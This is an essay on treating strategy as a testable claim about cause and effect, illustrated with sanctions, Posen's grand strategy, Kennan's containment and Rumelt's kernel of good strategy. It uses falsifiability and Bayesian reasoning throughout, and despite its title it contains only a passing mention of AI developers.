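# Strategy as a testable claim about cause and effect, and how it applies to plans for AI

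## What it means to treat a strategy as a claim about cause and effect

Strategy is choosing actions to bring about a wanted result when success is uncertain. The word comes from ancient Greece, where it referred to the art or skill of a general. Soldiers, executives and football coaches all use it now, and the historian Tami Davis Biddle, in *Strategy and Grand Strategy* (2015), found no standard definition even among people who write about national security.

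Some definitions treat a strategy as a theory, so that a person who adopts one claims that certain actions, through certain steps, will produce a certain outcome. That claim can be true or false, and evidence can count for or against it, as with the claim that a drug lowers blood pressure. The political scientist Barry Posen described grand strategy as a state's theory of how to make itself secure. Companies also make claims about what their actions will cause. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, maintains that releasing its AI systems gradually helps society adapt to them, and Anthropic, a competing developer, maintains that its stricter safety practice leads rivals to match it.

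Biddle reduces the idea to "if x, then y", meaning that if we use this resource, we will achieve that objective, or at least move towards it. She says the difficulty is in the "then", because the link between resource and objective rests on assumptions that organisations often leave unexamined.

The idea is much older than the practice of calling a strategy a hypothesis. In *On War*, the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz defined strategy as "the employment of the battle to gain the end of the War". In his account, the strategist links a series of acts that lead to the final decision, largely on conjecture. Some conjectures turn out wrong, so Clausewitz wanted the strategist to travel with the army and change the plan as events required. He regarded captured provinces, fortresses and roads as "intermediate links", which matter only for what they lead to.

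Clausewitz's example was the capture of Paris in 1814, which brought peace with Napoleon. He argued that the fall of the capital opened political divisions, which weakened Napoleon's power and means of defence and made further resistance impossible. If some outside cause had reduced the Allied armies by as much at the same moment, they would have lost their superiority, and taking Paris would have lost all its importance. In *War and Politics* (1973), the American nuclear strategist Bernard Brodie reduced this way of thinking to the question of whether the idea will work.

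### Goals, plans, policies and strategies

Brodie's question makes no sense when asked of a goal, which is only an outcome that somebody wants. Suppose a state has seized a province from its neighbour, and a group of governments has the goal of making it withdraw. They might also have a plan, which is a list of steps, such as freezing its assets on Monday, banning exports of machine parts to it next month, and cutting its banks off from international payments by the summer. They might have a policy too, which is a rule for action, such as refusing to trade with any state that annexes territory.

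The governments could have all three without any view about what would bring about the withdrawal. They could follow the policy on principle while expecting the occupier to stay. They have a strategy only when they add a reason why the steps should produce the outcome. Here the reason might be that sanctions will cost the owners of large firms money, that the owners will press the ruler to give up the province, and that the ruler will then do so.

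The philosophical paper *Strategy (Part I)* gives a good reason to distinguish strategies from plans, though ordinary usage is looser and Clausewitz himself wrote that strategy forms the plan of the war. Someone can plan a lazy Sunday (sleep late, have brunch with friends) without having a strategy for it. People need a strategy when a goal looks achievable but not inevitable, and when they have to choose among options that might fail. Strategies can also emerge unplanned, as when a player drifts into a pattern of moves that happens to be a way of winning. Nobody stated the causal claim in advance, but an observer can still state it and ask whether it is true.

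American officers learned a formula that blurs these distinctions. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point traces it to Colonel Arthur Lykke, who wrote in 1989 that strategy equals ends plus ways plus means. A staff can fill in all three terms without explaining how the means will achieve the ends. Meiser (2024), in *Bringing a Method to the Strategy Madness*, recalls arguing that the formula had turned strategy into an exercise in allocating resources, and he proposed defining strategy as a "theory of success" instead. Hoffman (2020), in *The Missing Element in Crafting National Strategy*, accepts most of this. He calls a strategic concept an untested hypothesis and quotes the strategist Colin Gray's remark that "strategies are theories". Unlike Meiser, he would repair the formula and keep it, since a clever way of acting still needs resources.

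The dispute matters in practice. Hoffman's examples include the American campaigns in Afghanistan and Iraq. In his reading, the planners had a theory of how their forces would defeat the enemy army, but no comparable theory of how that defeat would lead to a stable government.

### The links of a causal chain

Meiser asks strategists to draw their argument as a diagram of arrows, because in prose a writer can hint at causation without committing to it. The sanctions example looks like this:

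sanctions → economic loss → elite pressure → concession

This is a causal chain, an ordered series of steps from action to outcome, and each arrow is a link. Each link also needs a mechanism, the process by which one step produces the next, and each mechanism works only under certain conditions. In *International Economic Sanctions*, the economist Matteo Iacoviello (2025) describes the general logic of sanctions as raising the cost of a policy until it exceeds the policy's value to the target. He also sets out conditions that determine whether this happens, two of which appear in the table below.

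| Link | Mechanism | Condition it depends on | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions → economic loss | Firms lose buyers, credit and parts | The target cannot find other markets or suppliers | Output and trade hold up as well as in similar countries that face no sanctions |
| Economic loss → elite pressure | Owners who lose money want the policy changed | The losses fall on people whom the ruler needs | Owners stay silent, or draw closer to the state in return for help |
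| Elite pressure → concession | The ruler decides that the province costs more than it is worth | The ruler believes that compliance will end the sanctions | The ruler removes the critics and the troops stay |

Breaking the claim up like this makes it easier to see which step failed. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, the League of Nations restricted Italy's access to credit and military goods, but not to oil. Italy stockpiled, redirected its exports and imposed austerity. Iacoviello judges the measures too limited to do the regime much damage, so the first step, from sanctions to economic harm, was already weak. The sanctions did cause some hardship, but the Italian state used it to rally the public, which the sanctioning governments had not intended, and asked citizens to donate their gold wedding rings.

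More recent cases show trouble at the same points. Iacoviello reports research finding that American sanctions against Russian companies in 2014 left domestic firms outside the sanctions list short of credit, and that those firms shrank more than the companies Washington had targeted. The sanctions caused real losses, but to the wrong people for a strategy that works through targeted elites. *Why Sanctions Failed to Restrain Russia's Oligarchs* (Gelfand, 2026) describes companies that stayed in business through "regulatory arbitrage", the practice of exploiting differences between sets of rules. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, few sanctioned businessmen criticised the war in public, and those who did were mild.

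Iran offers better evidence for the later links. Mirko Draca and his co-authors studied firms on the Tehran Stock Exchange and concluded that multilateral sanctions may have given elite policymakers a reason to negotiate. They add that the whole Iranian economy suffered badly at the same time, which makes it hard to attribute that effect to pressure on elites in particular. *Understanding economic sanctions*, the introduction to a journal issue, reports that political scientists had paid almost no attention to how economic effects turn into political outcomes. Governments that impose sanctions to change a ruler's mind are therefore relying on the steps that researchers understand least.

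Suppose the whole chain appears to hold, and the owners complain and the ruler withdraws. An analyst still has to ask what would have happened if the governments had imposed no sanctions. If the occupying army was already running out of ammunition, the ruler might have left that same month anyway, and the sanctions would deserve little credit. Nobody can observe this counterfactual directly, so the analyst has to estimate it from similar cases or from documents about what the ruler was weighing. The same problem affects the best-known statistic in the field. Iacoviello cites a study by Gary Hufbauer and colleagues, which found that sanctions met their stated political aims in about a third of the cases it examined from 1914 to 2006. That figure alone does not show how many of those targets would have given in without sanctions.

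### Necessary causes, sufficient causes and better odds

"Sanctions cause concessions" can mean several things, and they differ a great deal in strength.

A cause is necessary when the outcome cannot happen without it, and sufficient when it guarantees the outcome. Sanctions are not necessary for a withdrawal, since occupiers also leave because they lose battles or because a new ruler dislikes the war. Sanctions are not sufficient either, since the United States imposed its embargo on Cuba in 1960 and kept it for decades without achieving its stated political objectives. The remaining claim is that sanctions raise the probability of a concession, written P(concession | sanctions) > P(concession | no sanctions), where the bar means "given".

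Most strategies can honestly claim only this. A strategist controls the opening action and then depends on the choices of other people, including an opponent who is trying to make the strategy fail. Length hurts as well. If each of the three links in the sanctions chain has a 70 per cent chance of holding once the one before it has held, the whole chain holds with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent. Every link looks like a good bet and the strategy as a whole is a poor one. (The ruler might still concede for some other reason, so this is the chance that the strategy works as described, which is lower than the chance of getting the province back.)

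So a sound strategy can fail more often than it succeeds. If sanctions raise the chance of withdrawal from 10 to 30 per cent, the troops will still stay 70 per cent of the time. Miller, writing in the military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, also warns that failure does not prove a strategy was bad, because unforeseeable friction can defeat a good one. That is fair, but it also gives an excuse to anyone whose strategy fails, and it raises the question of what evidence could count against a claim that is merely that a strategy improves the odds.

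### Falsifiability and degrees of evidence

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the classic account of how evidence defeats a theory in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, which he first published in German in 1934. A claim is falsifiable if it rules out some possible observation. "These sanctions will end the occupation within two years" is falsifiable, because it rules out finding the troops still in place on the first day of the third year. "These sanctions will work in time" rules out nothing that anyone could observe on any particular date. Popper's logic runs one way only. If a theory implies an observation and the observation fails to appear, the theory is false, but if the observation does appear the theory may still be false, since other theories could imply it too. (In practice a prediction also depends on auxiliary assumptions, background conditions such as no third country stepping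 in to buy the target's oil.)

A claim about probability fits this scheme badly. Someone who gives the sanctions a 30 per cent chance of success has ruled out neither success nor failure. Even ten failures in ten similar campaigns would not strictly contradict the estimate, because if it were correct, that would still happen about 3 per cent of the time. To address this, Popper proposed that scientists agree to treat extremely improbable results as refutations if they can reproduce them, but governments can seldom repeat a sanctions campaign under the same conditions.

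Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, describes how evidence can weaken a claim without refuting it. Its odds form is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before the new evidence comes in, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

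Take the claim that the sanctions will win a withdrawal through elite pressure. Hufbauer's one-third success rate gives rough prior odds of 1 to 2, which is generous because his count includes campaigns that succeeded by other routes. A year passes and no prominent business owner has complained. Suppose this silence had a 20 per cent chance if the strategy was going to work and an 80 per cent chance if it was not. The likelihood ratio is 0.2 / 0.8, or 1/4, and the posterior odds are 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. The probability that the strategy will succeed has dropped from 33 per cent to about 11 per cent.

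A defender might reasonably reply that owners in an autocracy complain in private, so a year of public silence was likely even if the strategy was going to work. If the chance of silence under a working strategy was 60 per cent, the ratio becomes 3/4 and the probability falls only to about 27 per cent. But this change also makes public complaint weaker evidence of success. A complaint would have multiplied the odds by 4 (0.8 / 0.2) under the first numbers, but would only double them (0.4 / 0.2) under the new ones. To keep the test honest, these numbers should be chosen before the year begins.

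Popper's refutation is the extreme case of the same rule. If a claim rules an observation out completely, the likelihood ratio for that observation is zero, so making the observation reduces the odds on the claim to zero, however high they were before. An observation with a ratio near one barely changes the odds. When the sanctioning governments announce that their measures are starting to work, the announcement is evidence of this kind, because they would very probably say the same if the measures were doing nothing.

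## Posen: grand strategy as a state's theory of how to produce security

A grand strategy is the same kind of claim as the one in the sanctions example, but it concerns a state's safety as a whole instead of a single province. In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), a study of France, Britain and Germany between the world wars, Posen defined grand strategy as "a state's theory about how it can best 'cause' security for itself". He described it as a chain of means and ends, and thought it should ideally include an explanation of why it would work.

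Posen also admitted that governments almost never state their grand strategies this rigorously. He offered the definition as a guide for analysts, who have to work out what a state's strategy is before they can compare it with another's.

### Threats, remedies and reasons

A state with a grand strategy in this sense has identified the likely threats to its security, devised political, economic and military remedies for them, and ranked both the threats and the remedies. It has to rank them because no authority stands above states to protect them, so the possible threats are many, and no economy can pay for a remedy to every one.

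Posen uses France's nuclear force in the early 1980s as an example of deterrence. The threat was Soviet aggression. The remedy was a fleet of missile submarines large enough to keep at least one at sea at all times, along with thirty-three bombers and eighteen intermediate-range missiles. The reason for expecting this to work was the belief that the prospect of losing even a few major cities would deter Moscow. A critic can challenge each part separately. Posen questioned the remedy when he noted that so small a force was more vulnerable to surprise attack than the American one. Someone could also question the reason by doubting that a French president would ever order a strike.

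The reasons for expecting a remedy to work matter most when it could make the threat worse. Posen argued that states can see one another's weapons but not one another's intentions, so they judge by the weapons. If a frightened state builds forces suited to attack, its neighbours become frightened too and arm or look for allies. The first state may end up less safe than before, which scholars of international relations call the security dilemma. A government that only lists threats and matches remedies to them will miss this problem.

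In *A Grand Strategy of Restraint*, Posen (2008) defined grand strategy more plainly, as a nation-state's theory about how to produce security for itself. Dropping the word "best" makes the claim easier to defend, since a policy can produce some security but less than an alternative would. In the rest of the paper, however, he argues for the stronger, comparative claim. He now wanted a strategy to explain why some threats deserve priority, as well as why and how the remedies would work. He also described a grand strategy as a set of arguments that a government should revisit regularly, and gave a democratic reason for writing it down: people can then criticise a policy when leaders propose it and evaluate it afterwards.

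Security has to be defined before anyone can say what produced it. Posen counts sovereignty, safety, territorial integrity and "power position", and treats the last as the means to the other three. In his later book *Restraint* (2014), power position includes a country's economic capacity. In *Disentangling Grand Strategy* (2018), the political scientists Avey, Markowitz and Reardon object that this makes wealth both a means and an end. If wealth is an end, Posen has to show that his strategy would make the United States richer than the alternatives would. If it is only a means, he has to say how much prosperity the country should give up for safety, and at what point becoming poorer would make it less safe. They judge that he largely avoids both questions.

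### Restraint and primacy as rival hypotheses

Avey and colleagues want people to argue about means and leave ends to politics, because research can show whether a policy serves an interest but not which interests a country ought to have. They therefore take the security, prosperity and liberty of the American people as fixed interests and ask which objectives and tools serve them.

They give the example of an alliance. Anyone who regards it as a tool has to show that it does some good, such as preventing a war, but if the alliance itself is listed as a national interest, keeping it becomes the goal and no evidence about its effects can count against it. They think a debate that evidence could settle needs agreement on interests, a clear statement of the theory behind each position, testable propositions drawn from those theories, and rigorous tests. In their view the existing debate met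 few of these conditions, if any, and they tried to supply only the first two.

The main disagreement is over how much the United States should do abroad, and restraint calls for much less. In 2008 Posen proposed that over ten years the United States turn NATO into a more traditional political alliance, bring most of its forces home from Europe, and phase out direct financial aid to Israel. It would keep its command of the sea, air and space so that it could still step in if a dangerous rival emerged.

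The opposing strategy has several names, including liberal hegemony, preponderance and primacy. Avey and colleagues divide it into three versions, which differ over international institutions, the spread of democracy and the use of force without allies. All three draw on hegemonic stability theory, the view that the world is more peaceful and prosperous when one state is much stronger than the rest.

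| | Restraint | Primacy |
|---|---|---|
| What makes the United States secure | Distance, nuclear weapons, and regional powers that check one another | A large lead in power, with alliances and troops abroad that keep key regions stable |
| Allies | They spend too little under American protection, and some take risks they would otherwise avoid | American protection calms them and gives Washington influence over them |
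| Rivals | They arm or combine against a power that presses on them | Most see no point in competing with so strong a state |
| Costs | They grow as resistance grows | They are affordable, and smaller than the cost of disorder |
| If America pulls back | Regional states arm and balance against the most dangerous neighbour | Balancing fails or works badly, and arms races and nuclear programmes follow |

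Much of the evidence that the two sides cite does little to show which is right. Posen points out that NATO's European members spend a smaller share of their income on defence than the United States does, and he calls this "cheap riding". Defenders of primacy also expect low spending, and welcome it, because neighbours who feel safe have no reason to start an arms race with each other. Low spending is therefore about equally likely under both theories. Only the bottom row of the table offers a sharp test, and running that test would require a large American withdrawal.

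Posen also cites the European Union's growing ability to run military operations without the Americans as a sign that states are hedging against American power, and its members' low spending within NATO as cheap riding. He calls the combination paradoxical. Both observations may be correct, but if arming and failing to arm both support restraint, European defence policy cannot count against it.

Nuclear proliferation offers a better test, though one result would matter more than the other. According to Avey and colleagues, if the American presence abroad leads more adversaries to seek nuclear weapons than it dissuades allies from seeking them, the case for restraint becomes stronger and the case for rival strategies weaker. The opposite finding would weaken the case for restraint less, because many of its supporters think nuclear weapons make war less likely, and Posen accepts that his strategy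 would tolerate some proliferation. Critics would then have to show that proliferation makes regions less stable and that this instability hurts the United States.

Forecasts with dates are rarer. Layne (1997), in *From Preponderance to Offshore Balancing*, argued that American preponderance could last perhaps another decade but not much longer, because new great powers would rise and the costs and risks would become unacceptable. Two decades later, by Avey and colleagues' count, the United States still had formal defence pacts with 68 countries, so Layne was wrong about the timing. He did better on the cause, since the political scientist Rebecca Lissner, in *What Is Grand Strategy?* (2018), took it as beyond doubt that the period of unrivalled American power had ended. Layne could still say that the strategy had become untenable and that Washington was suffering the consequences without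 admitting it. To rule out that reply, he would have needed to specify in 1997 what would count as an unacceptable cost.

Supporters of restraint handled a changed condition properly in the case of China. In 2008 Posen thought China was barely competitive with Japan, let alone the United States, and he considered a power able to dominate Europe and Asia a remote possibility. By 2018 some prominent supporters of restraint were recommending much the same China policy as their opponents. Avey and colleagues point out that Eugene Gholz, Daryl Press and Harvey Sapolsky, in an early statement of restraint after the Cold War, had already accepted that a large American role was necessary while the Soviet Union was a serious competitor. The exception was therefore part of the theory before China met it, not an excuse made up afterward to save the theory.

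### Containment and the end of the Soviet Union

The best-known American grand strategy began as a prediction in a magazine. The diplomat George Kennan published it in *Foreign Affairs* under the signature "X", as *The Sources of Soviet Conduct* (1947). His argument makes a chain:

firm resistance wherever Moscow pushes → Soviet expansion stalls for years → strain on the Soviet leadership → the breakup or mellowing of Soviet power

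Kennan gave a reason for each step. He thought Soviet leaders had no timetable, because they believed capitalism would eventually fall anyway. They would push wherever they could and retreat without panic when they met superior force, so steady resistance could stop them without a war, provided Western demands left Moscow a way to comply without losing too much prestige. Communist doctrine depended on the decay of the capitalist world, so if America visibly coped with its own problems, Moscow's supporters would lose heart and its foreign policy would come under more strain. Finally, he thought no messianic movement could face frustration indefinitely without adjusting to it.

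Some of this could be checked within a few years. If he was right, Soviet leaders should have backed down when they met firm resistance and pressed harder when the United States looked divided. His long-range prediction was much less precise. He asked his readers to suppose that the West contained Soviet power for ten to fifteen years, which would have run to 1962 at the latest, but he never said how soon afterwards the change would come. The Soviet Union lasted until 1991. "Breakup or gradual mellowing" also covers everything from the end of the state to a milder foreign policy. He did rule out a Soviet Union that remained as confident and expansive as before despite generations of firm resistance, but that would have taken generations to observe.

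The collapse fits Kennan's prediction, but it also fits other explanations, including one in his own article. He described an exhausted population, neglected farms and housing, poor roads and railways, and a political system with no settled way to transfer power. The only previous succession, from Lenin to Stalin, had taken twelve years to consolidate and caused millions of deaths. Kennan thought there was a strong possibility that Soviet power carried the seeds of its own decay, though he conceded that nobody could prove or disprove it. If he was right about the decay, the system might have failed even against much weaker opposition.

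Another explanation credits particular leaders' decisions in the 1980s with ending the Cold War. Lissner cites the historian James Graham Wilson, who called the war's end a "triumph of improvisation" and contrasted this with grand strategy.

Kennan never claimed that containment was sufficient. He wrote that it would be an exaggeration to say that American behaviour alone could bring about the early fall of Soviet power. He claimed that it could greatly increase the strain, which amounts to

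P(collapse | decay and containment) > P(collapse | decay alone)

The collapse is weak evidence that this is true, because people who believe in decay alone also expected a collapse. Better evidence would come from the middle of the causal chain, such as whether Soviet leaders who chose to retreat were reacting to blocked expansion abroad or to shortages at home. Because there was only one Soviet Union, historians have to look for that evidence in the record of what those leaders knew and argued about.

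People who say that containment worked may also mean something more modest, that it kept Moscow from attacking. This is the relevant sense when Posen wrote that containment and deterrence had worked against the Soviet Union, because he was arguing that the United States could have deterred Iraq without invading it. But Moscow might not have attacked anyway, since Kennan himself doubted that the Soviet leaders were committed to overthrowing the West by any given date.

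It is also unclear which strategy the events tested. Milestone Documents' *George F. Kennan*, a commentary on the article, explains that Kennan mainly meant economic and political pressure and regretted not setting clearer geographic limits, whereas the policy that followed became a military one. Layne also quotes NSC-68, the 1950 government paper that set out American Cold War policy, as saying that the United States would probably pursue the same policy "even if there were no Soviet Union". On his reading, Washington wanted preponderance all along and containment was one part of it, which explains why American commitments continued after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. If he is right, the collapse did not test the rest of the strategy.

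### Whether governments hold theories at all

All of this assumes that a state has a theory to test. Recordati (2020), in *Towards an Epistemology of Grand Strategy*, notes that quite a few scholars find the concept of grand strategy impractical and would scrap it. Others use the term differently. Silove (2018), in *Beyond the buzzword*, distinguishes three uses: grand plans, which are detailed and deliberate; grand principles, which are broad ideas that guide decisions; and grand behaviour, a long-term pattern in what a state does, which may or may not come from a plan or principle. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *On Strategy, Grand and Mundane* (2016) combines two of these uses, defining grand strategy as both a framework for government planning and a long-run pattern of behaviour.

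If grand strategy is only a pattern, Posen's definition seems to credit governments with ideas they may never have had. The historian Roland (2018), in *Article Review 93*, reports that Silove saw a related problem with inferring a state's principles from its actions, since different causes can lead to the same behaviour (equifinality). A state may keep troops abroad because its leaders believe a theory about regional stability, or because no official wants the blame for bringing them home.

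Posen's approach survives this objection if the analyst separates whether leaders believed that troops abroad prevent war from whether troops abroad actually do. An analyst can investigate the second question even if nobody in government ever held a view on it. Lissner adds that Silove's three categories are hard to separate in practice. Early American Cold War strategy had a principle (containment), a plan (NSC-68) and a pattern of behaviour that included the Korean War and the defence budgets. She regards the categories as three ways of measuring the same thing.

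Lissner sorts the research differently, by what scholars want to know. Some treat grand strategy as a variable and ask where it comes from. Others treat it as a process and study how governments plan, or whether they should plan at all, which Richard Betts and others seriously doubt. A third group treats it as a blueprint and recommends a particular strategy, such as restraint.

Lissner's variable category raises a deeper challenge to Posen. Strict structural realists explain what states do by the distribution of power among them, so they hold that a stated strategy has no independent effect and that a state would have done much the same without it. Lissner answers that these theories explain very little, because a great power can seek security in countless ways. She also finds a contradiction in the work of John Mearsheimer, who predicts that great powers will seek as much power as they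 can and then advises the United States to seek less. The United States could follow that advice only if his theory were wrong. Posen is less open to this objection because he wrote in 2008 that so much power would *tempt* the United States into activism, and a country can resist a temptation.

The process school instead replies that planning is worth doing regardless of the plan's content, because it makes officials think beyond their daily work. This is also a causal claim, but Lissner found no rigorous studies of which planning processes work better than others. She also found remarkably little research on what makes grand strategies effective.

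One problem for Posen's definition is that governments may write the theory afterwards, to make a series of decisions look deliberate. American presidents publish national security strategies because Congress requires them to. Lissner describes these documents as having to satisfy many agencies and audiences, so they tend to avoid hard choices. Analysts who distrust them infer the strategy from the government's behaviour instead, but once they know how events turned out, they can easily construct a theory that fits.

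The obvious safeguard is to test a reconstruction on evidence that wasn't used to build it. Posen suggested using a military's inventory of weapons as evidence of its doctrine, because doctrine strongly shapes which weapons a military buys. An analyst could infer a state's theory from the forces it bought in one decade, write the theory down, and then check whether it fits the state's alliances and budgets in the next.

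## Rumelt: diagnosis, guiding policy and coherent action

Richard Rumelt, who taught business strategy at UCLA and advised companies and government agencies, believed Kennan had supplied only part of a strategy. He thought Kennan had explained the Soviet problem and offered a general approach to it, but had not said what actions to take, which every president from Truman to George H. W. Bush then struggled to work out.

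Rumelt's *Good Strategy/Bad Strategy* (2011) uses the word kernel for the three-part structure that every good strategy shares. A diagnosis is an explanation of what makes the challenge hard, a guiding policy is an overall approach to the obstacles in the diagnosis, and coherent actions are the coordinated steps and spending that carry out the policy. Each part involves claims about the world, so a strategist can be right about one part and wrong about another.

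### How each part can be wrong

Rumelt's opening example is the Battle of Trafalgar in 1805, where Admiral Nelson had twenty-seven ships against a French and Spanish fleet of thirty-three. Opposing fleets normally stayed in line and fired broadsides at each other. Nelson sent his ships in two columns straight at the enemy line to break up its formation.

Nelson's diagnosis at Trafalgar was that he had too few ships for a conventional exchange of fire. His attack also depended on the predictions that the less-trained enemy gunners could not compensate for the heavy swell that day, so his leading ships would survive the approach, and that his more experienced captains would win the confused fight that followed. The enemy lost twenty-two ships and the British lost none. On a calm sea the attack might have failed, even though the diagnosis would still have been correct.

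A wrong diagnosis can misdirect the policy and actions built on it. When Lou Gerstner took over IBM in 1993, the company was in serious decline, and the usual explanation was that it did too many things itself. Specialist firms were now making chips, disks and software separately, so IBM was preparing to split itself up along the same lines. Gerstner concluded that IBM's range was an advantage and that the real obstacle was poor coordination between its parts. He kept the company whole and had it sell complete solutions to customers' computing problems. If the usual explanation had been right, better coordination would have done little good.

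Even a correct diagnosis is useless if the guiding policy doesn't address the problem. By 2006 American home sales had peaked, prices had stopped rising and foreclosures were increasing. The investment bank Lehman Brothers, a pioneer in mortgage securities that collapsed in 2008, responded by trying to grow faster than its competitors, which meant taking deals that they rejected. Its equity was only 3 per cent of its assets, so a fall of little more than that in their value would wipe out the owners' stake. A policy that addressed the weakness in housing would have reduced or limited this risk.

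Actions can also cancel one another out, even when each makes sense alone. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Getting strategy wrong*, Rumelt describes Dwight Eisenhower's 1942 plan to concentrate on invading Europe across the English Channel. The plan was code-named Bolero. A month later, President Roosevelt promised 100,000 soldiers and 1,000 aircraft to Australia. George Marshall, the army chief of staff, told Roosevelt that if he wanted to defend Australia, he should abandon Bolero completely. Roosevelt backed down.

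Rumelt counts the actions as part of the strategy. Executives often tell him that their strategy is fine and only the execution is poor, and he replies that people who say this have usually confused strategy with setting goals. Including the actions makes a strategy easier to test, because a badly chosen action then counts against the strategy. When a strategy is only a broad approach, its defenders can blame any failure on the people who carried it out.

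On page 241 of *Good Strategy/Bad Strategy*, Rumelt compares a new strategy to a scientific hypothesis and carrying it out to an experiment. He says good leaders adjust their strategies as they learn what works. The comparison is loose, because a company can't test the alternative under the same conditions, and a leader who keeps adjusting the strategy soon stops testing the original hypothesis.

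Ehrig and Schmidt (2022), in *Theory-based Learning and Experimentation*, quote the passage that follows in Rumelt's book and work out what such a test would involve. They ask strategists to write down a set of conditions, which they call premises, that are each necessary and together sufficient for success. If the premises are A, B and C, then

success ⇔ A and B and C

A theory fails if any of its premises is false, so showing that one premise is true doesn't settle whether the theory is right. Their example is Tesla, which wanted to become a major seller of mass-market electric cars. It needed a battery good enough for long journeys and could test batteries in prototypes before investing in mass production.

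Ehrig and Schmidt also show how an objection can reveal a premise that nobody had written down. Suppose a critic says that so large a battery will make the car more expensive than a petrol car. Anyone who still expects Tesla to succeed must now believe that customers will pay the higher price, and can go and find out whether they will. (Other researchers have run trials to see whether founders who work in this way make better decisions.)

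They add that strategists should be as willing to question a conclusion as they are to question its weakest premise.

### Four hallmarks of bad strategy

Rumelt's *The perils of bad strategy*, in McKinsey Quarterly, lists four hallmarks of bad strategy: fluff, failure to face the problem, mistaking goals for strategy, and bad strategic objectives. A strategy can fail without being bad in this sense. Nelson's strategy at Trafalgar would have been good even if he had lost, because he had a reason to expect success and the battle could prove him wrong.

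Rumelt uses "fluff" to mean an obvious statement in impressive language. He quotes a large retail bank that described its fundamental strategy as "customer-centric intermediation". Intermediation means taking deposits and lending them out, which is what banks do, and he found nothing distinctive in how this one treated its customers. The stated strategy therefore amounted to being a bank, and no result could count as evidence against it.

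Committees are prone to this kind of writing. In 1992 the executives of Digital Equipment Corporation, a struggling computer maker, disagreed over whether to keep building complete systems (Boxes), solve customers' problems (Solutions) or concentrate on semiconductors (Chips). Suppose one executive ranked them Boxes, Chips, Solutions; another Solutions, Boxes, Chips; and a third Chips, Solutions, Boxes. Two of the three then prefer Solutions to Boxes, two prefer Boxes to Chips, and two prefer Chips to Solutions, so whichever option is chosen, a majority would prefer another. The chief executive had asked for consensus, and the group settled on a statement about high-quality products and leadership in data processing, which everyone could accept because it committed the company to nothing.

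International Harvester, a maker of farm equipment and trucks, failed to face its main problems, which were grossly inefficient factories and labour relations that Rumelt calls the worst in American industry. Its detailed 1979 plan left out both. The plan forecast that Harvester's share of the farm-equipment market would rise from 16 to 20 per cent. That forecast could turn out wrong, but the plan gave no explanation for it that could be tested. When Harvester cut administrative costs, reported profits rose for a year or two, which could easily have passed for success. After a six-month strike, the company quickly began to collapse.

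The head of a graphic-arts company, whom Rumelt calls Chad Logan, mistook a goal for a strategy. His "20/20 plan" was to grow revenue by 20 per cent a year with a profit margin of at least 20 per cent. When Rumelt asked what would have to happen for this to come true, Logan talked about the will to win and said the company would keep pushing until it got there. If the company missed the target, he could always conclude that it had not pushed hard enough.

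Bad objectives come in two forms. One is a long list made in a meeting where everybody adds something. A mayor in the Pacific Northwest showed Rumelt a plan with 47 strategies and 178 action items, and item 122 was to create a strategic plan. With so many items, some will succeed whatever happens, and nobody can say which ones the town's future depends on. The other form is an objective that only restates the problem, such as telling a loss-making firm to become profitable. Failure to meet it shows only that the problem remains.

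### What *The Crux* changes

Rumelt hoped the book would improve how companies made strategy. In BCG Henderson Institute's *The Crux with Richard Rumelt*, an interview about his later book *The Crux* (2022), he says that many companies have got worse at it and blames their habit of starting from goals. He told Jenkins, in *Richard Rumelt on strategy*, that nothing in the kernel's three parts requires a strategist to work from a challenge, and that it is hard to have a strategy at all without facing the difficulties.

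Rumelt uses "crux", the climbers' word for the hardest move on a climb, to mean the most important challenge that a focused effort has a good chance of solving. As he tells it in McKinsey Quarterly, Elon Musk wanted to send a payload to Mars but found rockets too expensive, largely because nobody could reuse them. Reuse was difficult because a rocket had to come back through the atmosphere at full speed. Musk realised that fuel was much cheaper than vehicles, so a rocket could carry extra fuel and slow itself with its engines. Landing a rocket gently in this way became the crux for his company SpaceX, and a Falcon 9 did it in 2015.

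A diagnosis can therefore also be wrong if a strategist identifies the right obstacle but mistakenly believes that someone can remove it.

The later book also describes strategy as a kind of design. *Notes on The Crux*, a reader's commentary, includes a passage where Rumelt says a strategy comes from insight and judgement, not an algorithm. If so, nobody can derive a strategy from known facts and prove in advance that it will work, so the evidence has to come from testing its assumptions or trying it out. Dialogue Review's *The crux of the matter* found little new in the book for professional strategists but much to help general managers.

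### What the kernel leaves out

Rumelt's fullest business example is Nvidia, which made graphics chips for computer games. In 1995 a rival, 3Dfx Interactive, took the lead, and Nvidia's diagnosis was that it was losing the race for performance. Its guiding policy was to release a new chip every six months instead of the usual eighteen. To do this, it ran three development teams on overlapping schedules, invested in simulation to avoid delays, and took back control of the software that ran its chips. Intel entered the market in 1998 and left a year later. In 2000, 3Dfx's creditors started bankruptcy proceedings against it.

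This is a complete kernel, but it includes no probability of success, so it would have read the same whether Nvidia's managers put its chances at 20 or 80 per cent. It also had no deadline for the strategy as a whole to succeed, since the six-month cycle was only a schedule for the chips. Nor did it include a failure condition, such as a sales figure that would have shown that customers cared more about price than speed. Rumelt does advise people to write down what they expect to happen, and why, so they can check their judgement later. But he gives this as advice on thinking, and a strategy can have all three parts of the kernel without it.

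Rumelt's evidence that good kernels lead to success is also weak, because he selected the cases. He says the book's main insight comes from a lifetime of work as a consultant, adviser, teacher and researcher. He mostly describes winners that had a kernel and losers that lacked one. To show that a kernel improves the odds, someone would also need to count the companies that had good kernels and failed, and those that had none and prospered. He admits that good strategy looks simple and obvious "in retrospect", and an author who already knows which companies won can more easily find a kernel in whatever they did.

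The case of Digital Equipment could count against Rumelt. The company did eventually choose, under a new chief executive who backed Chips, and still lost its independence in 1998. Rumelt says the decision came five years too late. He may be right, but one could explain the failure of any focused company in the same way.

In the case of Iraq, the problem is different because the strategy changed at the same time as more troops arrived. Rumelt credits the improvement after 2007 mainly to General David Petraeus, who had American troops concentrate on protecting civilians so that they would feel safe enough to inform on insurgents. But Petraeus also arrived with five additional brigades. Rumelt himself recognizes the danger of mistaking an association for a cause. In the interview with the BCG Henderson Institute, he says that people in big houses tend to have big cars, but buying a big car will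 not get anyone a bigger house.

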